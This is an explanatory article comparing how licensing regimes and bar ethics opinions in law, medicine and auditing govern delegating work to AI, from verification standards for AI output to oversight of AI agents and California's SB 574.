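# How professions decide which tasks can be delegated to AI

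## What does it mean to delegate a professional task to AI?

Delegating a professional task means having someone or something else do it while the professional stays responsible for the result. Lawyers hand research to paralegals, doctors leave vaccinations to nurses, and audit partners send junior staff to compare invoices with ledgers. Since chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, all three professions have also begun handing work to AI. Their regulators now have to decide whether AI may do a given kind of work and how closely a licensed person must check the output.

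### What a licence reserves

A professional licence reserves certain acts to the people who hold it and makes them answerable for those acts. In the United States, the states issue these licences and enforce the restriction with criminal law. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 6126* makes practising law without an active licence a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The Texas Legislature's *License to Practice Medicine* allows only licence holders to practise medicine, and its *Practicing Medicine in Violation of Subtitle* makes a breach a third-degree felony, with each day counting as a separate offence.

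The law reserves much less work for accountants than for lawyers. The Minnesota Legislature's *Unlawful Acts* allows only licensed accountants to issue reports on financial statements after attest services, such as audits, in which the accountant vouches for the figures to outsiders. The Oregon Legislature's *ORS 673.320* lets anyone prepare tax returns, give management advice and even prepare financial statements, as long as they issue no report on the statements. So software that fills in a tax return in Oregon isn't doing work reserved for licensed accountants, but software that drafts legal advice for the public might well be doing work reserved for lawyers.

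### Delegating to people

A paralegal is a trained legal worker without a licence to practise law. The American Bar Association's *ABA Model Guidelines for the Utilization of Paralegal Services* (2018) let a lawyer give a paralegal almost any task the lawyer would normally do, including legal research. The lawyer must make sure the paralegal has the right education and experience, give adequate instructions, monitor the work and review the finished product. The lawyer always remains responsible for taking on the client, setting the fee and giving the legal opinion. However, a paralegal may help prepare the opinion, and may pass the lawyer's advice on to the client as long as the paralegal does not interpret it or add to it.

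States differ on which tasks lawyers can delegate to paralegals. Connecticut and Florida allow a paralegal to handle a real estate closing without a supervising lawyer in the room, provided the paralegal gives no legal advice. Georgia treats the closing itself as the practice of law. Lawyers were being disciplined or sanctioned for failing to supervise delegated work long before AI. In 1996 Maryland's highest court suspended a lawyer for 90 days, partly for leaving a case to a paralegal without reviewing the work. Two years later a federal court in Pennsylvania sanctioned another lawyer, who had neither ensured a paralegal's training nor supervised the paralegal's handling of a subpoena.

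In medicine, doctors usually delegate through a standing order, a signed instruction that covers a class of patients in advance. Temple University's *Standing Orders for Vaccination* (2019) explains that without such an order, medical practice laws would stop staff who cannot prescribe from giving the vaccine. Under a standing order, a nurse can assess a client's immunisation status and vaccinate according to an approved protocol, without an examination or direct order from the doctor at the time (Community Preventive Services Task Force, *Increasing Appropriate Vaccination*).

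The doctor's effort goes into writing the standing order. The North Carolina Division of Public Health's *Standing Orders* (2026) recommends such orders for needs that recur with little variation. Each order must define the patients, what the nurse should ask and observe, the treatment, and when the nurse must contact the doctor, such as when there is a contraindication. The agency trains the nurses, and the doctor reviews and signs the order again at least once a year. The nurse may not make a diagnosis. Similarly, the Texas Legislature's *Authority of Physician to Delegate Certain Medical Acts* does not allow a public health department's order for preventing or treating disease to cover an act that requires independent medical judgment.

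The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its supervision standard, *AS 1201* (2010), requires the partner in charge of an audit to make sure that junior staff know the objectives of their procedures and report significant issues to their superiors, and that someone reviews whether their results support the conclusions. Senior staff can do much of that review, but the partner must personally review the significant judgments and findings, and remains responsible for the whole audit. How much supervision a junior needs depends on the company, the task, the junior's skill and the risk of a material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to investors).

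In all three professions the delegate also carries some responsibility, so the comparison with software is weaker here. A nurse can lose their licence. The New Jersey Supreme Court held in 1992 that a paralegal who notices that the lawyer's supervision is illusory must understand that continuing amounts to unauthorised practice. The PCAOB expects every member of an audit team to speak up about significant disagreements. An AI system can flag a problem if its makers have built it to, but nobody can discipline it when it fails to. Under the commentary to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015), lawyers should already allow for their human assistants' lack of legal training and exemption from professional discipline. The same reasoning seems to call for more care with software.

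### Three arrangements for checking

Under full checking, a licensed person checks every output before anyone uses it, as when a lawyer looks up every case cited in an AI-written brief before filing it. Verifying an output means comparing it with an independent source, such as the cited case. Reading a draft to see whether it sounds right is a weaker check, partly because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.

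Under sampling, a person checks some of the outputs, chosen by a stated method, and infers the quality of the rest. Sensible sampling requires a tolerable error rate, the highest rate the reviewer will accept in the unchecked outputs. Texas already requires something like sampling for human delegates. A doctor there who lets a nurse practitioner prescribe must sign a written agreement that provides for chart review and for documented meetings at least once a month. The doctor and nurse decide how many charts to review, and the statute sets no error rate. The patient may have been taking the drug for weeks by the time the doctor opens a chart, so the review mostly protects later patients.

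When no person checks an AI system's output before it takes effect, safety has to come from testing the system in advance, limiting what it can do, monitoring results, and escalation, in which the system hands a case to a human instead of deciding it. The nearest human precedent is vaccination under a standing order, where the doctor doesn't see the patient beforehand, though the comparison is imperfect because a licensed nurse does.

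AI is unsupervised when its output takes effect before a licensed person has checked it. Full checking prevents this, sampling allows it for outputs outside the sample, and having no prior check allows it for all outputs. Sampling is often combined with having no prior check. For example, a clinic could let every output take effect immediately and have a doctor inspect a fraction of them at the end of the month.

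### Language models, hallucination and agents

Much of the AI that professionals delegate tasks to runs on a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It answers a question piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of what came before. Further training steers it towards answers that people rate as helpful and correct.

That basic procedure does not make the model look anything up. A court citation has a regular form (two party names, a volume, a page, a court, a year), and a model trained on thousands of them can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that no court ever decided. Fluent, plausible output with no basis in fact is called hallucination. Many legal products reduce the problem by first searching a database and giving the model real documents to work from, but the model can still misdescribe them. The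 State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the outputs are probabilistic. The same question can get different answers, and one good answer is only modest evidence that the next will be good. Vendors also change their models, which is why the State Bar wants lawyers to reassess a tool periodically.

Much medical software is a different type of AI that reads images. Its developers train it on scans that doctors have labelled, and it returns a score or a flag. Its typical mistakes are missed disease and false alarms, and because it does not write text, it cannot invent a legal precedent.

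A chatbot produces text, and a person then decides, carefully or not, what to do with it. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a file system or an email account. The model picks an action, the software around it carries out the action and reports the result, and the model picks the next action without a new prompt from a person. The State Bar's examples include revising pleadings over several rounds, preparing responses to an opponent's requests for evidence, and handling the first contact with new clients. Agents are difficult to supervise for two reasons. Later steps rely on the results of earlier ones, so hallucinations can compound. The process may also never pause at the point where a lawyer would naturally have read the draft, unless someone designs it to.

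State bars disagree about whether the rules on human assistants cover such systems. According to the Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025), that state's rule on nonlawyer assistants applies only to humans, and software falls under the lawyer's duties of competence and confidentiality. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), Oregon's bar used the assistant rule but had the lawyer supervise the company that provides the agent. California treats supervising "technological agents" as part of a lawyer's duty of competence. The practical difference is probably small for a lawyer who has to answer for a mistake.

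### Who makes the rules, and how far they bind

Statutes bind everyone, and prosecutors can enforce many of them. Rules of professional conduct bind the members of a profession, who can lose their licences for breaking them. A state's highest court usually adopts the rules for lawyers. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules, but they are not binding until a court adopts them, as the Massachusetts court did in March 2015 with its version of the rule on nonlawyer assistance. Most rules come with official comments, which help lawyers interpret them but impose no separate duties.

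Ethics opinions rank lower because they are advisory. Muchman (2024), a member of the American Bar Association's committee, explains that the committee issues its opinions to guide courts, lawyers and the public in applying the Model Rules. Its opinion on generative AI is Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Washington's bar goes further and attaches a notice to its opinions that its governors do not approve them individually and that they do not represent the bar's official position. A lawyer who ignored a clear opinion would still find it hard to justify that to a disciplinary panel.

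California shows how advice on AI can become more formal. The California Supreme Court (2026) directed the State Bar to consider moving the principles of the Bar's 2023 AI guidance into the comments to the rules of conduct and adding material on agents. The State Bar rewrote the guidance and proposed amendments. *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (Dent, 2026) notes that the amendments would change only the comments, not the rules themselves.

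A judge imposes court sanctions on a particular lawyer for conduct in a particular case. The judge doesn't need an AI-specific rule to do this, because lawyers' duty to check their filings is much older than AI. Medical device regulation applies to manufacturers. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell higher-risk medical software and for which uses, while the states regulate the doctors who rely on it. Auditing standards work much like law, because the PCAOB can fine a firm that breaches them or bar it from auditing listed companies.

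### The seven criteria

These sources use different vocabularies, but when they deal with delegation they look at much the same things. Seven labels cover them.

| Criterion | What the professional has to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Does the work call for professional judgment, meaning decisions that the rules reserve to the licensed person? | A paralegal may research a point of law but may not take responsibility for the opinion. |
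| Kind of tool | Who built the system, for what use and on what terms? | The Washington State Bar Association tells lawyers to avoid consumer tools that cannot reasonably protect client information. |
| Track record | How well has this delegate done this task before? | An audit partner watches a new recruit more closely than a proven one. |
| Stakes | Who suffers if the output is wrong, and how badly? | Texas doctors may delegate the prescribing of Schedule II drugs, which include many strong opioids, only in certain hospital and hospice care. |
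| Ease of checking | How much work does verification take? | A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute; finding what a summary of 10,000 documents left out could take weeks. |
| Degree of autonomy | How much can the system do before a person steps in? | The State Bar of California forbids lawyers to let AI file court documents on its own. |
| Answerable person | Who bears the consequences? | A Texas doctor remains responsible for the medical acts of a delegate. |

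The criteria sometimes conflict. An invented citation can ruin a case but is among the easiest errors to catch. A summary for internal use may carry low stakes but be almost impossible to verify without redoing the reading. The PCAOB partly resolves this for auditors by requiring supervision in proportion to the risk of misstatement. Bar guidance mostly leaves individual lawyers to weigh the criteria themselves.

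## What do bar ethics opinions let lawyers leave unchecked?

Bar opinions on AI mostly tell lawyers to check its output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 also describes work that a lawyer need not check in full. Mississippi's bar copied that passage into its own opinion four months later, but Washington's and Alabama's bars left it out of their later opinions. In March 2026 a committee of California's bar drafted a much stricter standard, then softened it within three months.

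### The contract example

Rule 1.1 of the Model Rules, the duty of competence, requires lawyers to be as thorough as the client's matter reasonably demands. Starting from this rule, the ABA committee concluded that the right amount of checking depends on the AI tool and the specific task it performs for the client. The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) reproduces the passage word for word.

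The committee gives the example of a lawyer who uses generative AI (AI that produces new text or other content) to summarise a large number of long contracts. If the lawyer first personally reads a smaller subset, checks the AI's summaries against them and finds the summaries accurate, the lawyer "would not necessarily have to manually review the entire set of documents".

Suppose a company is buying a competitor that has 400 supply contracts, and the buyer's lawyer needs to know which suppliers can end their contracts if the competitor is sold. The lawyer reads 40 of the contracts, finds that the AI summarized them well, and relies on its summaries for the other 360. If the AI missed an exit clause in one of those, its summary will read as smoothly as the rest, and the client may only learn of the clause when the supplier uses it.

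The committee did not specify how large the subset should be, how the lawyer should choose it, or what error rate would be tolerable. A lawyer who tested the tool on only the ten shortest contracts would still fit the example. It is also unclear whether the test documents must come from the same matter. The word "subset" suggests that they must, but the committee asked only that the lawyer had "previously tested" the tool, which could include a trial on another client's contracts a year earlier.

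### The general grounds for checking less

After the example, the committee gave broader grounds for lighter review. A tool may need less checking if it is designed for the practice of law or if it performs a discrete legal task, such as generating ideas. In either case, good past experience with the tool further supports lighter review.

Of these cases, less checking is easiest to defend when a lawyer uses the tool to generate ideas. A lawyer who asks for ten possible arguments will research the promising ones anyway, and a bad suggestion takes only a minute to read. A tool's design for legal practice is a weaker reason to check less, because the vendor's intent doesn't show how often the tool is right. In all these cases, the committee wrote only that the tool "may require less" verification or review. It never approved using output with no review, but it didn't set a minimum either.

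### What stays with the lawyer

Some work stays with the lawyer however good the tool is. The ABA committee does not let lawyers rely solely on AI for tasks that call for professional judgment, such as advising clients or negotiating their claims. Because the rule is against relying "solely" on AI, a lawyer could presumably let it draft a letter of advice, as long as the lawyer then decides whether the advice is right. The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) is stricter and prohibits lawyers from delegating to generative AI anything that might count as practising law, such as negotiating claims.

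Judgment is hard to separate from clerical work in contract summaries. Finding a termination clause is close to clerical, but deciding that an unusual promise to cover the other side's losses isn't worth mentioning takes judgment. A tool that summarises a large set of contracts makes many such decisions, and a lawyer who reads only the summary doesn't see what the tool left out.

Visitors to a law firm's website read a chatbot's answers before any lawyer does. Florida's bar applies its older guidance on staff who interview prospective clients, which requires them to identify themselves as nonlawyers, ask only for facts, give no legal advice and pass legal questions to a lawyer. A chatbot must also make clear that it is an AI program. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) warns that a chatbot giving specific legal advice without a lawyer's review may amount to unauthorised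 practice, and that the lawyer who deployed it may be responsible. So Florida, at least, accepts unsupervised AI for collecting facts, but neither bar accepts it for legal advice.

### Five state opinions compared

Of the five state opinions compared here, only Mississippi's adopts the ABA's sliding scale. Its committee was asked whether a lawyer must verify the accuracy and sufficiency of "all work" that generative AI performs. It affirmed a duty to verify such work, without the word "all". It advised lawyers to treat the tool as a "virtual assistant" and to "trust but verify", with the amount of verification depending on the circumstances. It added a condition, in its own words, that the lawyer should determine whether there is a reasonable basis for trusting the output.

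Florida's opinion, issued six months before the ABA's, requires lawyers to verify the accuracy and sufficiency of all research that AI performs. Sufficiency is harder to verify because a lawyer can quickly confirm that a cited case exists, but has to redo some of the research to know whether the AI missed a more important one. For other work, Florida asks lawyers to review AI output when they would review a paralegal's.

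Florida's bar also warned lawyers against encouraging clients to rely solely on AI work product, such as due diligence reports, without the lawyer's personal review. A due diligence report sets out what a buyer's lawyers found in the target company's contracts and records, so it is much like the output in the ABA's contract example. The two opinions may still be compatible, because Florida requires the lawyer to review the report, which does not necessarily mean opening every contract behind it. A Florida lawyer could read all 400 summaries critically, question the odd ones and still leave most of the contracts unread.

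The Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations also wrote before the ABA. Their *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tells lawyers to check all citations and the material cited, and to make sure that AI-generated content is truthful, accurate and legally sound. AI tools do not replace a lawyer's own review of cases and statutes. The opinion also expects lawyers to make sure that a model's training data is accurate, unbiased and ethically sourced, which seems impossible in practice for a lawyer who subscribes to a commercial model.

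The Pennsylvania committees also described technology-assisted review, an older practice in which lawyers leave most of the documents unread. In large lawsuits, each side may have to search enormous collections of emails and files for relevant material. Experts label a smaller set, and software extrapolates their judgments to the rest. Those who run the process generally use statistical models or sampling to measure how well it worked. The committees did not object to this practice, but they treated generative AI differently because it creates content, and they derived the duty to verify citations from that difference.

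The distinction makes sense for invented cases, because sorting software can misfile a real email but can't make one up. A contract summary falls in between, since the contract is real but the summary is new text. The ABA's example follows the same logic as technology-assisted review, but without the measurement that makes that process credible.

In its 2025 advisory opinion, the Washington State Bar Association agreed with Opinion 512 about when lawyers should tell clients about AI but did not address the passage on lighter review. Most of its guidance came through hypothetical cases. In one, a junior associate accepts an AI tool's research without verifying that the cited cases are accurate or relevant, makes minor edits to the tool's draft motion (a formal request to a court) and passes it to a partner. The committee faulted the associate's competence and diligence. In another, a senior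 partner files an AI-assisted motion after a cursory glance, and the judge finds misquoted cases. The committee found that the partner had failed to supervise.

Alabama's bar calls for the most checking. Its checklist has lawyers confirm that they personally reviewed all AI-generated content and independently verified every case citation, statute and factual assertion against authoritative sources. The bar also says lawyers should compare AI summaries of facts with the underlying documents and have a second lawyer or a senior paralegal review AI-assisted briefs. It likens an AI draft to a first-year associate's first draft, which needs substantive review and not just proofreading. It also says lawyers should record which tool they used, what they asked it to do, what it produced and how they verified the output.

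A lawyer who followed Alabama's checklist literally in the contract example would have to compare all 400 summaries with their contracts, which would remove most of the time saved. But the bar presents these steps as best practices under existing rules, so skipping one on a minor task would not automatically break a rule.

| Opinion | Date | What the lawyer must check | Lighter review for some AI work? |
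|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | July 2024 | An amount that depends on the tool and the task | Yes |
| Mississippi Bar | November 2024 | The same, plus whether there is a reasonable basis for trust | Yes, in the ABA's words |
| Florida Bar | January 2024 | All research; other work as for a paralegal | Only as far as a paralegal's work would allow |
| Pennsylvania Bar Association and Philadelphia Bar Association | 2024, before the ABA | All citations and the material cited; general accuracy of content | No |
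| Washington State Bar Association | 2025 | Citations, legal arguments and factual soundness, mainly through examples | No |
| Alabama State Bar | 2026 | All content; every citation, statute and factual assertion | No |

Alabama's bar still cites Opinion 512 with approval, including the ABA's warning that a lawyer who submits AI-generated work without independently verifying it can violate the duties of competence and candour to the court. So the ABA wants lawyers to verify a brief before filing it, regardless of what the opinion's passage on lighter review allows. A lawyer who reads only that passage could miss this.

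### Does the passage contradict its own evidence?

The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) criticizes bar guidance that allows lighter review of AI output. It describes a hypothetical lawyer who does legal research with an AI product built for lawyers, has used it before and has never seen it invent a case. All the grounds for lighter review seem to apply, so the lawyer checks less and eventually files a fake citation.

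Opinion 512 itself cites a Stanford study in which legal research companies' AI systems hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. These systems were designed specifically for the practice of law, which is supposed to justify less checking. The committee also called AI tools "a rapidly moving target" whose features would change unpredictably, yet it let lawyers rely on past experience with them. The critic argues that a lawyer's experience with a tool last week may not predict how it behaves today.

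Past experience can also mislead lawyers about how far to trust a tool, because they know only about the errors they noticed, and they will notice fewer if they check less. In one of the Washington committee's invented cases, an injury lawyer named Lola uses a tool that the firm has tested and that gives consistent results most of the time. After a run of successful cases, Lola becomes complacent about checking it. The committee used the case to discuss what lawyers should tell their clients and did not rule on the reduced checking, but Lola has roughly the experience that the ABA counts in favour of lighter review.

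The critic also objects to the contract example because the committee left out the conditions that would make the test meaningful. The committee did not mention the risk of the matter, the consequences of a missed provision, or whether the subset represents the whole. It also did not account for changes between the test and the real work, when a vendor may update the model, the search system that feeds it documents, or the software that converts scanned pages into text. The critic would accept subset testing for limited triage or a first pass if the test is recent, specific to the matter, proportionate to the risk, and uses the same tool, workflow and documents.

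The best reply comes from the Mississippi committee, which wrote before this criticism appeared. It accepted that lawyers cannot rely on AI indiscriminately, but said there is no point in using the tool if they have to repeat all of its work by other means. A defender could add that "less" checking is still checking, and that Mississippi requires a reasonable basis for trust. A lawyer who knows that research products have erred 17% to 33% of the time has no such basis for trusting their citations. On that reading, the study limits when the passage applies but doesn't contradict it.

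Mississippi's argument is much stronger for contracts than for citations. Looking up a cited case takes a small fraction of the time the research took and catches the most embarrassing type of error, so the time needed is no reason to skip it. With a contract summary, the only way to be sure that nothing is missing is to read the contract, which is the work the lawyer was trying to avoid. A rule of full verification would make the tool nearly pointless for summaries, and a well-designed test on a subset is a reasonable alternative.

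The disagreement is also narrower than it seems, because the critic recommends a sliding scale too, saying that lawyers should verify outputs "according to risk" and treat an output as unverified if it may affect legal advice, court filings, factual representations or client rights. The critic bases the amount of checking on the stakes, whereas the ABA bases it on the tool, the task and past experience. But the critic's list covers nearly everything a client pays for, including most contract summaries, so it is unclear how much lawyers could leave unchecked.

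The critic seems right that the ABA should have kept legal research out of the passage on lighter review and attached conditions to the contract example. The Stanford figures cover products available by mid-2024, and current ones may do better. But that would be a reason to rely on a current test of the product, and a lawyer would still learn very little from the phrase "designed specifically for the practice of law."

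### California's two drafts

California's bar twice drafted comments that the state's Supreme Court had asked it to consider. On 13 March 2026, its ethics committee approved a draft comment to the competence rule saying that a lawyer using any technology, including AI, "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawSites (2026), a legal technology blog, pointed out that the draft had no exception for routine tasks or low-stakes matters.

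That wording would have ruled out the ABA's contract example, since every summary used for the client is an output. For some tasks, such as asking AI for possible lines of questioning for a witness, it is also unclear what verification would involve. And because the draft covered all technology, it might have applied to the results of an ordinary database search.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the revised text that the committee approved on 12 June, after the first comment period closed on 4 May. The new comment requires professional judgment regarding all aspects of the lawyer's use of technology, including inputs and outputs. The duty to verify now applies to legal authorities. A lawyer who cites one to a client or another party must verify that it exists and is accurate. A separate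 comment to the rule on candour requires the same for citations to courts, and requires lawyers to ensure before filing that no authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. The committee proposed that comment in March and did not change it.

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority cited to a court | Verify | Verify |
| Legal authority cited to a client or another party | Verify | Verify |
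| Contract summary used for a client | Verify | Use professional judgment |
| List of possible arguments used for a client | Verify | Use professional judgment |

The State Bar said it made the revisions in response to public comments, but not which objections persuaded the committee. One plausible reason is that the March wording was hard to apply to ideas and summaries. The June draft is much closer to the ABA's position. A lawyer with 400 contracts could use professional judgment to test the tool's output on a subset and rely on it for the rest. Unlike the ABA, the committee did not suggest that a tool's design for legal work or the lawyer's past experience would support that decision, which avoids the problem with the Stanford study.

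The June draft may have narrowed the duty to verify too far in one respect. Suppose AI compiles a timeline from an injured client's medical records and gets the date of an operation wrong. The timeline cites no legal authority, so the specific duty to verify doesn't apply, although a wrong date could damage the case as much as a wrong citation. Alabama's checklist covers factual assertions, so it would require the lawyer to check the date. In California the lawyer would still have the general duty of competence, but would have to work out what it requires.

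Both California texts are committee drafts. The second comment period ran until 6 August 2026, and the California Supreme Court has final authority over the rules. The proposals change the comments to the rules, so LawSites somewhat overstated their effect when it described them as putting AI duties into the enforceable rules. A disciplinary panel would still probably take a comment more seriously than informal guidance.

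The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, include a guideline on diligence and verification. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) covers separate legislation.

### Which of the seven criteria the opinions use

All six opinions reserve professional judgment for lawyers and hold them responsible for the work, whichever tool produced it. Most also single out legal research and citations for checking.

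Only the ABA and Mississippi let lawyers check less based on the kind of tool and its track record. The other bars also consider the kind of tool, but largely because of confidentiality. Alabama, for example, prefers paid systems with contractual data protection to free consumer ones. It also wants lawyers to look at a tool's published accuracy rates before adopting it, but doesn't let them check less when the rates are good.

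The stakes of a task play a smaller part in these opinions than one might expect. Alabama calls the duty to verify especially acute for court filings, legal citations and statements to courts or third parties, but the ABA's lighter-review passage does not mention what happens to the client if a summary is wrong. None of the six opinions makes ease of checking an explicit test, although Mississippi's defence of lighter review depends on it.

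The ABA's scale takes little account of how autonomous a tool is. It assumes that the tool gives its output to a lawyer and does nothing further until the lawyer acts. Alabama's bar treats AI agents separately and advises a documented human review before an agent takes any action.

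## Which legal tasks may an AI agent carry out on its own?

American bar guidance allows AI agents to work fairly freely inside a law firm, where they can search files, sort documents and write drafts. A person should be involved before anything important leaves the firm, especially legal advice, court filings and letters that create obligations. An English regulator has gone further by authorising a firm whose AI chases small debts, with the client approving each step.

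### Acting before anyone reads

A lawyer has to open an AI-written draft to use it and so has at least a chance of catching a mistake, but an agent with access to an email account can act without anyone checking its work first.

Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to handle the scheduling emails in a lease dispute. The opponent asks to postpone a hearing by three weeks, and the agent agrees because the calendar is free, even though the client's lease runs out in two weeks. The agent's reply contains no invented case or false statement, and a lawyer who saw it as a draft would have spotted the problem at once. But by the time the lawyer reads it, the opponent is relying on the new date, and the lawyer has to ask for the old one back as a favour.

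Some actions are much easier to undo than others. If an agent saves a contract in the wrong folder, someone can move it, but if it emails a confidential memo to the other side, nobody can make the other side forget it. Agents also work quickly, so one misunderstanding could affect many clients overnight.

### California's guidance on agents

In *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, a staff report dated 14 May, Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) asked the State Bar of California's trustees to approve its rewritten AI guidance. The State Bar says that, "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review", a lawyer must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, prepare and file pleadings, or otherwise act as the client's representative.

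A lawyer must review and approve every document before it reaches a court, and an agent may not communicate with the court or make representations on the lawyer's behalf. The State Bar also forbids lawyers to let agents send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. This may be the broadest restriction in practice, since almost any email about a case contains client information. It would have covered the scheduling email. The reviewer only has to be human, so a trained paralegal could presumably do the review.

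The State Bar did not define "meaningful" supervision. In one passage, it makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings", which seems to require them to check everything. In another, it asks for oversight mechanisms proportionate to the system's autonomy. Such a mechanism could be a person reading every output, but it could also be a spending limit, a block on outgoing email or a log that someone inspects each morning.

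Unlike the ABA's sliding scale, the principle that more autonomy requires more oversight does not let a firm reduce oversight because a tool has worked well in the past. The firm can still reduce it by giving the agent less freedom. For example, an agent that can draft emails but not send them needs much less oversight than one that can also send them.

A firm might connect an agent to its email, calendar and client files. The State Bar warns that a badly configured agent could carry information from one client's matter into another's, and it tells lawyers to limit and monitor the agent's access. An agent that can see only one client's files can't disclose another client's secrets, even if it misunderstands its instructions.

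### Oregon's engagement letter

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208) allows lawyers to use chatbots and agents, with conditions, for client intake, the first contact between a firm and someone who may want to hire it. The bar's governors approved the opinion in February 2026.

The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who gives a system the goal of taking on a person as a client. The system splits the goal between several agents. One collects the person's information, another drafts an engagement letter setting out the terms on which the lawyer would take on the client, and a third enters the details into the firm's records. If one of the agents concludes that sending the letter would help to win the client, it may send it without consulting the lawyer.

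In Oregon, whether someone has become a client depends on what that person reasonably believes. The recipient of the letter could therefore be the client of a lawyer who has never heard of them but may already owe them competence, diligence and communication. If the recipient had ten days left to bring a claim, the lawyer might be held responsible for missing the deadline, even though nobody at the firm had opened a case.

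Checking for hallucinations would not have prevented this, because the letter might be accurate and well written. Sending it was a sensible way to pursue the goal the lawyer set. The lawyer's mistake was to give the system both a broad goal and the power to send letters.

A firm can also lose existing clients through intake. A person who describes a dispute to a chatbot may reveal enough to disqualify the firm from acting for the other side, even if the firm never takes the person's case. The Oregon bar therefore wants lawyers to promptly enter these people into the system they use to detect conflicts of interest.

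The bar recommends clear disclaimers and an automatic alert to a responsible lawyer whenever a conversation might have created a client relationship. Trained staff may do the follow-up review. A lawyer should interview each prospective client before going ahead, partly because the rules forbid soliciting people who are too distressed to choose a lawyer sensibly, and a chatbot may not detect the distress.

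The Oregon bar accepts unsupervised chatbot conversations that a lawyer reads soon afterwards. It is more cautious about actions such as sending a letter, but wrote only that it would be "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for them. The difference makes sense because a lawyer can usually correct a misleading answer the next morning, while a person who has received an engagement letter may already have stopped looking for another lawyer.

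The New York State Bar Association covers agents in Guideline No. 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", which comes after a separate guideline on supervising nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems. The title focuses on what a firm has authorized a system to do. This seems the right basis for setting limits, because a simple program that can send letters can do more damage than a far more capable one that can only draft them.

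### What does it mean to "delegate the practice of law"?

California has gone beyond guidance and passed a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its central sentence is "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law".

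In professional rules, "delegate" usually covers work that the lawyer stays responsible for. If it had that meaning here, the sentence would forbid nearly all legal work with AI. Fraser (2026), in *California SB 574*, worries about this reading and points out that the bill's other duties allow AI use under supervision, but this one is a flat prohibition. California courts have long treated giving legal advice and preparing legal documents as practising law. More than 15 years ago, they even applied the term to software that gave customised suggestions on filling in court forms. On this reading, a lawyer could not ask AI which form to file, even if they intended to check the answer.

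The governor's office reads the sentence more narrowly. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a ban on "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs and providing legal judgment. According to Carolino, the law firm Holland & Knight thinks AI may still assist with research, drafting, document review and correspondence, as long as lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment and analysis.

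The rest of the statute supports the narrower readings. Under the next paragraph, a lawyer who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law" must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct its errors, and must disclose the use of AI for all documents submitted to a court. These duties would be almost pointless if lawyers could not use AI for legal work. The statute also forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part" of their decision-making, but the sentence about lawyers does not include those words.

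Fraser's reading still has some basis, because a single act can count as practising law. An unlicensed person who gives one neighbour tailored legal advice may have broken the law, even without taking on the whole case. It would be a little odd if the phrase covered a letter written by an unlicensed person but not the same letter written by AI. The legislature's papers don't settle the matter either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), written for a hearing on 1 July, calls AI "unsuited to practice law unsupervised", which suggests that supervised use is fine. But the version of the bill before that committee did not yet contain the ban on delegation.

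Three common tasks show how much depends on the reading.

| Task | Strict reading: no legal work by AI | Narrow reading: no handing over of legal judgment |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of a contract, which a lawyer then revises | Forbidden | Allowed |
| First draft of a contract, which goes to the client unread | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Overnight document review, tested by a lawyer before use | Doubtful | Allowed |
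| Overnight document review, with the selected documents going straight to the opponent | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Reply telling a client the time of a meeting | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Reply telling a client whether to accept a settlement, sent unread | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the narrow reading, whether an AI agent may write the first draft depends on what the lawyer does with it afterwards. A lawyer who rewrites a weak clause has clearly exercised judgment. It is harder to classify a lawyer who skims the draft and signs it, because they have adopted the work without really exercising judgment.

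The overnight review is difficult because it involves thousands of small decisions. Whether an email is relevant to a lawsuit is often obvious, but whether it is privileged (protected from disclosure because it contains confidential legal communication) can be a hard legal question. Holland & Knight lists discovery review among the tasks AI may assist with. But a lawyer who let an agent make the final privilege decisions would be delegating legal judgment, and would usually struggle to undo a wrong disclosure.

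Of the three tasks, replying to clients leaves the least room for error, because the job is finished once the agent sends the message. The replies are also rarely easy to classify as advice or administration. A client who asks when the hearing is may also ask whether they need to attend, and the answer could depend on a rule about attendance and on whether the lawyer plans to call the client as a witness. A firm that lets an agent answer routine questions needs the agent to recognise such messages and escalate them to a lawyer.

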